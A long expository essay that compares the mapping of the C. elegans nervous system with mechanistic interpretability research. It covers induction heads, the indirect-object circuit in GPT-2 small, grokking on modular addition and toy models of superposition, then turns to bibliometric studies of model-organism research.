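Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, which makes mutants easy to find. If a worm has one good and one damaged copy of a gene, a quarter of its offspring will inherit two damaged copies. Self-fertilisation also allows even nearly paralysed worms to reproduce. Brenner treated worms with a chemical that damages DNA and searched their descendants for abnormalities. His 1974 paper described about 300 mutants with mutations in about 100 genes, 77 of which affected movement. He planned to look for what had changed in the nervous systems of such mutants, which required knowing what a normal nervous system looked like.

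### Three lists

John Sulston found that he could watch cell nuclei divide inside a living worm. By the early 1980s, Sulston, Robert Horvitz, Judith Kimble and others had traced every division from the egg to the adult hermaphrodite's 959 body cells. The pattern is almost the same in every worm.

The wiring diagram took 15 years. John White first built a computer system for tracing neurons, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough. White and the technician Eileen Southgate then traced the neurons by hand, writing a coloured number on each one and following it through thousands of photographs of slices. No series of slices covered a whole worm, so they combined several animals. The diagram, published in 1986, had 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly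 between cells.

According to Emmons, a later check with fluorescent labels found a single tracing error. But for 25 years the wiring diagram was only nearly complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a reanalysis from 2011, reports a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming without justification that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

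The genome sequence followed in 1998, the first for any multicellular organism. When sceptics suspected an undiscovered connection, Brenner liked to answer that there were no other wires. Because its wiring diagram is complete, the worm is the closest biological parallel to reverse-engineering a small network. A researcher can go through the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small one at a time, as worm biologists can go through 302 neurons, without worrying that an unlisted one is producing the behaviour they are studying.

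### What the diagram explained

The diagram was most useful for explaining movement and touch. The shapes and connections of the motor neurons suggested that one set drives the worm forward and another backward. White, Sulston and Martin Chalfie tested this by killing cells with a laser, the biological counterpart of ablation in interpretability research. Chalfie and Sulston then found the touch sensors. When they killed certain cells under the skin, the worm stopped responding to a stroke with an eyebrow hair. The sensors in the head connect to the circuit for moving backward and those in the tail to the circuit for moving forward, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it.

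Even for the touch response, biologists could not have identified the essential connections from the wiring diagram alone, and ranking connections by their number of synapses would have led them to the wrong ones. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one class is essential for the response, and they connect to it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touch on the head, the key connection accounts for only 2 of 58 synapses.

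Most of the worm's other behaviours depend on a densely connected network of neurons in the head, where a signal can get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps, and no clear circuits stood out. By 2013 biologists could assign a function to over 60 percent of the worm's neuron types, mostly by killing cells, but they did not know what most of the connections did. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, still describes the circuits behind behaviour as incompletely known, despite newer wiring diagrams of both sexes.

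Brenner's mutants gave similarly mixed results. His laboratory used electron microscopy to examine worms with defects in 30 of the movement genes. Eight of the genes encode parts of synapses, 11 encode general cell machinery, 8 encode proteins that switch other genes on or off, and 3 belong to a signalling system that guides growing nerve fibres in all animals. One of the genes that switch others on or off is *unc-4*. Worms without it can swim forward but curl up when they try to reverse, because some of their backward motor neurons receive inputs that normally go to forward ones. Brenner had also expected to find many genes for molecular labels that let neurons recognise their partners, but few have turned up, and Emmons could not say why.

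### What the diagram leaves out

Electron micrographs show where a synapse is but not whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and they give only a rough idea of its strength. They also don't show neuromodulators, chemicals that drift between cells and change how neurons behave. These include monoamines, such as dopamine, and neuropeptides, which are short proteins. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) counted more than 250 known or predicted neuropeptides in the worm and drafted a partial map of which neurons send them to which. In 2023, William Schafer, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez, Petra Vértes and Isabel Beets produced a fuller "wireless" map (UKRI, *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*). In that map, the average neuron has more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones.

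The neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann went further in *Beyond the connectome* (2012), arguing that each wiring diagram encodes several circuits, some active and some latent at any moment, and that modulators and sensory context select among them. For example, the chemical synapses of a pair of sensory neurons called ADL make the worm avoid a certain pheromone, while their gap junctions with a hub neuron, RMG, encourage it to join other worms. A neuropeptide receptor on RMG can silence the gap-junction route without silencing the synaptic one. The diagram includes the connections for both behaviours, but a biologist could not tell from it alone which one the worm is about to perform.

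### Measuring the signals directly

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's anatomy predicts the signals between its neurons. They bred worms whose neurons fire when hit by a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they triggered one neuron in the head and recorded the others, in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The head has 188 neurons, which makes 35,156 ordered pairs, and they measured 23,433 of them. Only 1,310 of these, or 6 percent, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many of the other measured pairs gave inconclusive results rather than evidence of no response.

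Directly wired pairs were more likely to respond than distant ones, as anyone would expect. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no response, and some pairs with almost no anatomical path between them responded strongly. The team also built a computer model of the wiring, taking connection strengths from the anatomy and signs from gene activity, and compared its predictions with the measurements using

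R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0. When the team fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements, without allowing new connections, the match improved but was still poor.

Neuromodulators explain part of the gap. Mutant worms with impaired neuromodulator release had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons, 4 percent of the 1,310, that responded in ordinary worms but reliably did not respond in the mutants. This suggests signalling without a wired connection, and they regard the figure as a lower bound. The worms were also immobilised and belonged to a sluggish strain, and wrong assumptions in the model could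 account for some of the mismatch.

The same Princeton group has since revised its account, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (August 2025). It trained a new model on part of the 2023 data, allowing signals to travel only along anatomical connections. The model predicted the rest of the data well, even for neurons with no direct synapse between them, but did badly with a scrambled wiring diagram or none. The wiring therefore matters a great deal, but researchers needed activity recordings to use it. In a second preprint, the group found that clusters of heavily wired neurons mostly do not coincide with clusters that respond together.

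Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, called the successful model a potentially significant advance but pointed out that only the model "knows" where the causality comes from. The group can now predict many of the worm's responses but cannot explain why they occur.

### The simulated worm

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), written by a researcher who works on the problem, reports more than 25 years of failed attempts to turn the diagram of 302 neurons into a working simulation. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that gave the right reaction. A model built this way can behave correctly even if its mechanism differs from the real worm's.

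OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, began around 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was starting a rival effort at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. He gave up in 2012, and the problem remains unsolved. According to Asterisk, the obstacle is a lack of data. Researchers usually measure a neuron's electrical properties with electrodes, and they can measure only about three neurons at a time this way.

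Boyden and Körding (2025) give a similar diagnosis in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. They say existing datasets are too small to build a whole-worm model and come from different worms, which makes it hard to combine data on wiring, molecules and activity. They want several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated over many animals, and think new microscopes make this feasible.

Researchers keep producing partial models of the worm. Peking University describes one by Lei Ma's team that links neurons to a body and its surroundings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, covers only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026) sets a modest test for its 302-neuron model: the simulated crawling should come within 15 percent of laboratory measurements. The project's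 roadmap leaves a full 959-cell worm to its sixth phase. Even a model that passed the crawling test might have neurons that work quite differently from the worm's, as the Hiroshima model's did.

### Was the worm a disappointment?

The subtitle of the forum post *Whole Brain Emulation*, "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years", was a harsh but roughly fair summary of efforts to simulate the worm. It leaves out most of what biologists gained from studying the worm.

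Sulston and his colleagues traced the cell lineage and saw that the same 131 of the 1,090 body cells the hermaphrodite produces always die. Horvitz found two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, that these cells need in order to die, and a third, *ced-9*, that protects cells from death. Humans have a counterpart of *ced-3*, and programmed cell death turned out to be a general feature of animal life. Brenner, Horvitz and Sulston shared a Nobel Prize in 2002.

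Andrew Fire and Craig Mello discovered RNA interference while injecting worms with RNA for a muscle protein. Single strands had no visible effect on movement, but two matching strands together switched off the worm's own gene. Biologists now use this method to switch off chosen genes in many species. In 1994, Chalfie used a green fluorescent protein from a jellyfish to see individual cells in a living worm, and laboratories around the world copied the technique.

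These discoveries are good evidence that the worm was not a failure, but weaker evidence that the wiring diagram was valuable. The cell death findings came from the cell lineage, which was also a complete list. The work on RNA interference and the fluorescent protein needed a transparent, easily injected animal and a community that shared its methods, and would probably have happened without the diagram. Viren Jain, who works on brain mapping at Google, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that the worm had "a complex legacy". The article notes that biologists knew next to nothing about how the worm's neurons worked when the diagram appeared.

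Brenner's choice of animal contributed to that ignorance. The small size that made the worm mappable also made its neurons too small for the electrodes of the day. For electrical measurements, biologists turned to *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm of pigs that grows to 10 centimetres and whose motor neurons clearly correspond to those of *C. elegans*. For decades, biologists therefore knew more about the anatomy of *C. elegans* than about its physiology. Brenner's own interests also shaped what they learned about the worm. When Horvitz proposed to study learning, Brenner replied that he didn't think worms learned anything, although they do.

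### Where the parallel with networks fails

Much of what makes the worm hard to understand does not apply to artificial networks. A researcher can read the sign and size of every weight in GPT-2 small, and can read or patch any activation. The model also has no equivalent of neuropeptides, which carry signals between neurons outside the synapses in the wiring diagram. Interpretability researchers also start with an exact working copy of the system, which researchers simulating the worm have spent 25 years trying to build.

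Boyden and Körding hope that once biologists know the parts of a brain and how they interact, they can simulate it and design from the bottom up, as engineers do with microchips. Researchers already have all of that knowledge for a trained network. It makes experiments easy to run, but they still cannot explain most of what the network does. Some of the worm's problems also have close parallels in interpretability. The touch circuit shows that a large number of connections can be a poor guide to importance, and Bargmann's latent circuits resemble a network whose fixed weights support different computations on different inputs.

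C. elegans cannot settle how useful a complete description is, because nobody has ever had one that included the worm's signals. Perhaps biologists would understand the wiring in its head if they could record every neuron, synapse and peptide at once. Experience with artificial neural networks suggests that much would still be unexplained.

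## Close reading of four textbook results and the yardsticks they left behind

Between 2021 and 2023, interpretability researchers explained a few small pieces of network behaviour in unusual detail, and four of those explanations became the field's textbook cases. They show how attention heads continue a repeated sequence, how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence, how a tiny transformer does clock arithmetic, and how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. The networks were small even by the standards of the time, but researchers in 2026 still use the tasks, the vocabulary and the ways of deciding whether an explanation has succeeded.

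### Induction heads and the reusable part

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to read algorithms directly from a transformer's weights. To make this manageable, they used at most two layers and left out the feed-forward blocks, which they had made little progress in understanding. Those blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team called leaving them out a major weakness.

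That left only attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the list of numbers there. It compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions, gives most weight to the best matches, and adds a transformed version of their values to the current position's list. One set of weights determines where the head reads and another determines what it writes, so the team could study the two separately.

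A single layer of attention heads can do only crude copying. The key at a position depends on the token there and not on earlier ones, so a head can find an earlier "Potter" but cannot find whatever came after the last "Mrs". In one single-layer network, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. They also made predictable mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because no part of it depends on all three words at once.

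With two layers, one head can use another's output. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later another A. In the first layer, at the position of B, a "previous-token head" attends one position back and adds a record that the preceding token was A. In the second layer, at the second A, another head forms a query for A. Its keys include the first layer's record of preceding tokens, so the best match is at the position of B. The head copies B from there, which raises B's score as the next token. The team called this second head an induction head.

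"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested its account of induction heads on a random string of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a string, yet the heads still attended to the right positions. The paper also checked the weights. If the account is right, one matrix should match each token with itself, and another should raise the score of whatever token the head attends to. Both should then have mostly positive eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction it does not turn), and for the induction heads they did. The team regarded this as strong evidence of copying but not proof. They also corrected one of their diagrams after finding a bug in their software.

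Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made a much bigger claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in front of it without any change to its weights. They measured it with a simple score:

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token.

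"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 models through training and scores each one by subtracting its loss at position 500 from its loss at position 50, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. Single-layer models, in which induction heads cannot form, never showed this jump. After the jump, one model was better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

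The team also intervened to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it. They mixed each position's key with the key before it, which is what a previous-token head would otherwise do, and single-layer models then developed the in-context learning they had lacked. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads removed nearly all in-context learning. The evidence was weakest for the largest models, which mattered most. These had up to 13 billion parameters, and the team had no ablations for them and rated the evidence as correlational.

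In 2021 "induction head" referred to a loose cluster of behaviours and mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues later defined it by behaviour alone. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Researchers can measure both behaviours in any transformer without analysing its weights, which is probably why the induction head became the standard example of a named, reusable part. But this definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and the team had already seen signs that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour in a different way, using information about position. One of their induction heads, which also helped translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

 

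Later researchers often describe new parts by their relation to induction heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables instead of tokens, and compares them with the standard kind. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds "context matching heads" and reports that induction heads learn less from context when researchers silence these new heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a copying score to select the top 2 percent of heads in each layer, then compares the effects of removing those heads and removing random ones.

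The in-context learning score was a more troublesome yardstick, because using it instead of few-shot accuracy can change which attention heads seem to matter. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact code for the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. They first measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new question correctly after seeing ten worked examples. Many heads behave a little like both kinds, so they removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. But when they used the in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads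 in models above 345 million parameters. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure accounts for most of their disagreement with the earlier work.

Olsson and colleagues had explained that "in-context learning" has both meanings and said which they were using, so much of the confusion came from later readers. Their data also gave reason for caution about the score, because a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model got nearly the same one, although the larger model predicted tokens better at every position.

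*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. One of its models, which runs the same block of layers more than once, gained more from context than a standard model did, but its predictions were still worse at the end of the text. Its higher score therefore came entirely from making worse predictions at the start.

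### Indirect objects and three tests for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) moved from toy transformers to a real language model, GPT-2 small. It examined how the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The team chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice and give the one left over.

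"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on sentences generated from 15 templates, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". The paper measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. The right name received only 49 percent of the probability on average, because other words can also follow "to", but the score difference doesn't include them.

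The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a finer form of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, while path patching changes it only along the direct route to a chosen destination. This separates heads that affect the destination directly from heads that act through others. The replacement values came from sentences that had the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so there was no single right answer.

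In forward order, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce the same information by a second route, through the token after the first "John".
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and change the queries of the heads in the next step, so that those heads attend less to "John".
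4. Three name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. Induction heads got their name from how they predict the next token, but in this circuit they help to mark where "John" was. A researcher therefore cannot infer from a high induction score what a head contributes to a particular circuit.

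Two further classes of head complicate the circuit. Two "negative" name movers lower the score of the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. When the team silenced all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 percent, because eight "backup" name movers took over. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

The backups showed that a circuit can perform well and still omit parts the model uses, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let F be the average score difference, M the whole model, and C the circuit, with every attention head outside it fixed at its average output over the three-name sentences.

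- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of parts taken from the circuit.
- Minimality requires that, for each part, there is some set K whose removal makes that part matter noticeably.

Testing for completeness reveals duplicate circuits that a faithfulness test misses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one will still get a perfect faithfulness result. Removing that circuit from both the researcher's explanation and the full model exposes the mistake, because the explanation then contains no components while the model can still do the task.

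The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of the original score difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1 percent. Completeness gaps were small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found a set with a gap of 3.09, or 87 percent of the original score difference. The team reported that the circuit failed this test, its hardest.

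The 87 percent also depends on what the team left intact. They did not intervene on the feed-forward blocks, and the model could not do the task when they removed all of those blocks after the first layer. Averaging over sentences with the same grammar also preserved the information that a name should come next. The figure therefore measures how well 26 heads choose between two names while much of the model is still running.

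The same paper also compares the full circuit with a simpler one that lacks the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit had a smaller faithfulness gap, 0.1 compared with 0.46, even though it was easier to prove incomplete. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have preferred the worse explanation.

Faithfulness nevertheless became the most familiar of the three tests, and a likely reason is that it takes only one comparison. A full completeness test would have to cover every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang and colleagues also tried a more practical check. They added a second "Mary" to the sentence, which should confuse a mechanism that detects duplicates, and the model then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from under 1 percent. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

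The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with existing work on the circuit. The last reason grows stronger with every paper, much as each fruit fly mutant made the next mapping experiment more useful. Researchers also use the circuit to check the results of automated methods, although *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 has memorized the circuit's main classes of heads.

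### Modular addition and the complete algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues tried to work out a network's whole algorithm. Their one-layer transformer had four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. It took two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such problems, so the team could check every one.

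The network trained on 30 percent of the problems. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned to solve nearly all of the rest too. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed improvement, known as grokking, in 2022.

The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, it represents a number n by the cosine and sine of the angle w_k n, where w_k = 2πk/113. Call the angle for the first number A and the angle for the second B. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two using school trigonometry:

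cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The last set of weights compares the result with every possible answer c. The output score is approximately

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where the α_k are fitted weights. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1.

Modulo 113, 100 + 50 equals 37. Frequency 14 places each number n on a circle of 113 steps, 14n steps round. After whole turns are dropped, 100 sits at step 44 and 50 at step 22. Adding these rotations gives step 66, the position of 37. But 45 and 29 are only one step away, at steps 65 and 67, so this circle alone gives 37 a score of 1 and each of them 0.998. The other four frequencies arrange the numbers differently. With every α_k set to 1 for simplicity, the five cosines add up to 5 for 37, but only about 1.40 for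 29 or 45. The number 38, which is next to 37 in ordinary counting, gets about −1.97.

This formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the team replaced the scores with the formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula left out had slightly hurt performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing all the others improved it. The match was looser inside the network, where a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in only 433 of the 512 neurons. Calling the network "fully reverse engineered" is therefore a little generous, though this result came closer than any earlier one in this group.

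The team also used the explanation to learn something new about grokking, by tracking how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies during training. The rotation algorithm had mostly formed by about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen problems was still poor. That performance improved suddenly later, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers. A new finding like this is better evidence of understanding than a high score, although Nanda and colleagues noted that their measures were specific to this task and could not predict when grokking would happen.

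The modular addition result set the standard of recovering a complete algorithm and checking it against the weights. It became familiar enough for *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) to use as a case study. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical groups, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the same test for trigonometric terms to a network that generates images. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits, even for addition.

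Work on multiplication gives the clearest sign in this literature that an example can steer researchers through the tool used to study it. Nanda and colleagues had found their five frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. When other researchers used the same transform on networks that multiply, they found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the transform, which suits addition. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. A transform designed for these exponents showed a few clean frequencies. The textbook case had led researchers to the wrong transform, but it probably also gave them a reason to expect a clean algorithm.

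### Superposition and the search for features

*Zoom In* had proposed superposition in 2020 to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network in which they could watch it happen. The network squeezes a list of n features, x, into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

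Each column of W is the arrow that represents one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The team generated artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

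With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose that the pentagon's arrows all have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then

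WᵀWx = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309).

The two values of 0.309 are false signals for absent features. A bias of −0.309 brings them to zero, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the output is (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). This removes the interference but also reduces the true signal from 1 to 0.691. Weaker signals lose a larger share of their value, so 0.5 becomes 0.191 and anything below 0.309 disappears. The arrows in the trained networks were longer, which partly compensated for this loss. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a full-strength signal is output as 1, although weaker ones are still output too small.

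The arrangement works only if features are rarely active together. If the first and third are both active at full strength in the original pentagon, the output is (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0), which is zero for both active features and positive for the second, which is inactive. At 90 percent sparsity, two or more of the five features are active in about 8 percent of inputs. At 50 percent sparsity, that rises to 81 percent, and the errors would outweigh the benefit of the extra features.

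This was good evidence that networks can use superposition, and it clearly explained when superposition helps. It was weaker evidence about language models, because the team had assumed that the world consists of separate, sparse features. They thought superposition would probably generalise, but suspected that pentagons and other neat shapes might be specific to the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) has since used a version with 1,000 features to study how performance changes with model size.

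Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the hidden feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. The second was an existing mathematical problem called sparse coding, and it led to the sparse autoencoder. The toy network turns many features into a few dimensions and back again. A sparse autoencoder does the reverse, turning a model's activations h into a longer list of features f and then rebuilding them:

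f = ReLU(Eh + e)

h′ = Df + d.

E and D are weight matrices, and e and d are biases. Training minimises the squared error between h and h′ plus a penalty on the total size of f, which keeps most features at zero. A successful sparse autoencoder given only points from the pentagon network's two-dimensional layer would learn five features whose arrows in D are spaced 72 degrees apart.

By 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere were training sparse autoencoders on real language models. Sparse coding is decades older than the toy result, but the result gave them a reason to use it and a place to test it. It also left a yardstick, the number of true features recovered. Researchers can count these in the toy network but not in a language model, where, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, nobody knows what the true features are or how many exist. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes,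 such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, how few features it needs and whether people can name them. An autoencoder could do well on all of these and still split the activations in a way that doesn't match how the model uses them.

### What clean tasks leave out

All four results involve a clean task, a small network and a correct answer that the researchers knew in advance. In most cases, they knew only the correct output. Wang and colleagues knew which name should come next, and Nanda and colleagues knew every sum, but neither team had an independent description of the mechanism to compare with its own. The superposition researchers were the only ones who knew what the network had to store, because they had generated the features themselves.

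These conditions rule out a lot. When a model writes a persuasive letter or decides whether to refuse a request, no single token is correct, so there is no pair of scores to subtract. Feed-forward blocks in language models also get little attention, since the work on induction heads began by removing them and the work on indirect objects left them alone. Tasks without a simple rule are harder still. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that even in modular arithmetic, some operations have no known formula to look for. A behaviour that depends on thousands of small contributions might never produce a publishable diagram. The textbook cases are therefore a poor guide to how much of a typical network people could explain in this way.

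Later papers show that researchers took up these results, but we can't tell from them what those researchers would have studied otherwise. The topics might well have attracted attention anyway. In-context learning was already famous because of GPT-3, Power and colleagues had published on grokking, and superposition had been an open question since 2020. Independent interest is less able to explain why researchers kept using the same measures. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrarily", and four years later Kapl and colleagues still measured in-context learning between positions 40–60 and 490–510.

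## Publication counts: how concentrated research is, in biology and in interpretability

Researchers still use the textbook tasks and measures, but finding out how many papers do something else requires counting across a whole literature, not just listing examples. Biologists have made several such counts, some covering many decades, and the results seem to conflict. The counts for interpretability are newer and rougher.

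### Which organisms are on the list

Anyone who counts papers on model organisms must first decide which species qualify. Several studies start from the official list of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the NIH named eight organisms in 2000: the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the clawed frog *Xenopus*, the worm *C. elegans*, a social amoeba and baker's yeast. It added thale cress, a small plant, in 2001, and the chicken, a bread mould, the water flea and fission yeast by 2007.

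Sources disagree on the date of the NIH list of model organisms. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, dates it to 1999, while Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication trends in model organism research*, say that the NIH gave some organisms special status in 1990. The earlier date may come from a 1990 report on the Human Genome Project, whose shorter list included *E. coli*. The NIH's list of thirteen organisms does not, so a count that followed it strictly would classify *E. coli* as a non-model organism, despite its role in molecular biology.

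### One journal and all of biomedicine

Dietrich and colleagues tracked papers on the NIH's model organisms over 40 years and sorted the articles published in the journal *Genetics* since 1960. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* reports their finding that model organisms accounted for about half of the *Genetics* articles in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 75 percent from 1990 onwards. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 25 percent of articles on other organisms in 2010 supplied 75 percent of the journal's species diversity.

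Both figures can be true at once. For example, if 75 of 100 articles covered five standard species and the other 25 covered fifteen other species, the non-standard species would account for a quarter of the articles but three-quarters of the species. Overall diversity in *Genetics* was about the same in 2010 as in 1960, and the number of species had gone up. Critics who say that model organisms crowd out other research are therefore right about the share of articles in this journal, but not about the range of species.

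Dietrich and colleagues found roughly constant publication rates for several organisms on the NIH list, including both yeasts, so a place on the list did not guarantee growth. But paper counts don't measure how much each paper contains. *Model organism databases* confirms that researchers publish about 500 papers a year on fission yeast, and reports that each one now has much more information than between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, when a typical paper might describe a single gene.

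Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, searched the titles and available abstracts of all 18,698 papers from the journal's first century. Nearly half of the papers had appeared in the last 20 years, so raw counts would have risen for almost any organism, and Telis and colleagues used proportions instead. The fruit fly's share stayed stable throughout, while the shares of yeast, *C. elegans* and thale cress grew rapidly. A field can replace one standard with another without becoming much broader or narrower. Plants as a group held about the same share at the end as at the beginning, but early plant papers were almost all about maize, and thale cress had since taken over nearly half of the mentions.

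Mentions of *E. coli* fell, and Telis and colleagues suggest this was partly because it had become a laboratory tool, which authors mention only in the methods section. A keyword search can therefore miss a standard that authors consider too ordinary to mention elsewhere.

Biomedicine as a whole has instead become less concentrated on model organisms. In *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research*, Peirson, Kropp and colleagues (2017) used software to identify organism names in text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their sample as 817,239 publications. The use of model organisms in this sample fell from about 26–28 percent in the 1980s to 21–22 percent in the 2010s. The diversity of organisms rose from 1975 until the late 1990s and then levelled off. In *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* (2017), Peirson calls the overall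 rise in diversity surprising, given how many philosophers had lamented biology's narrowness.
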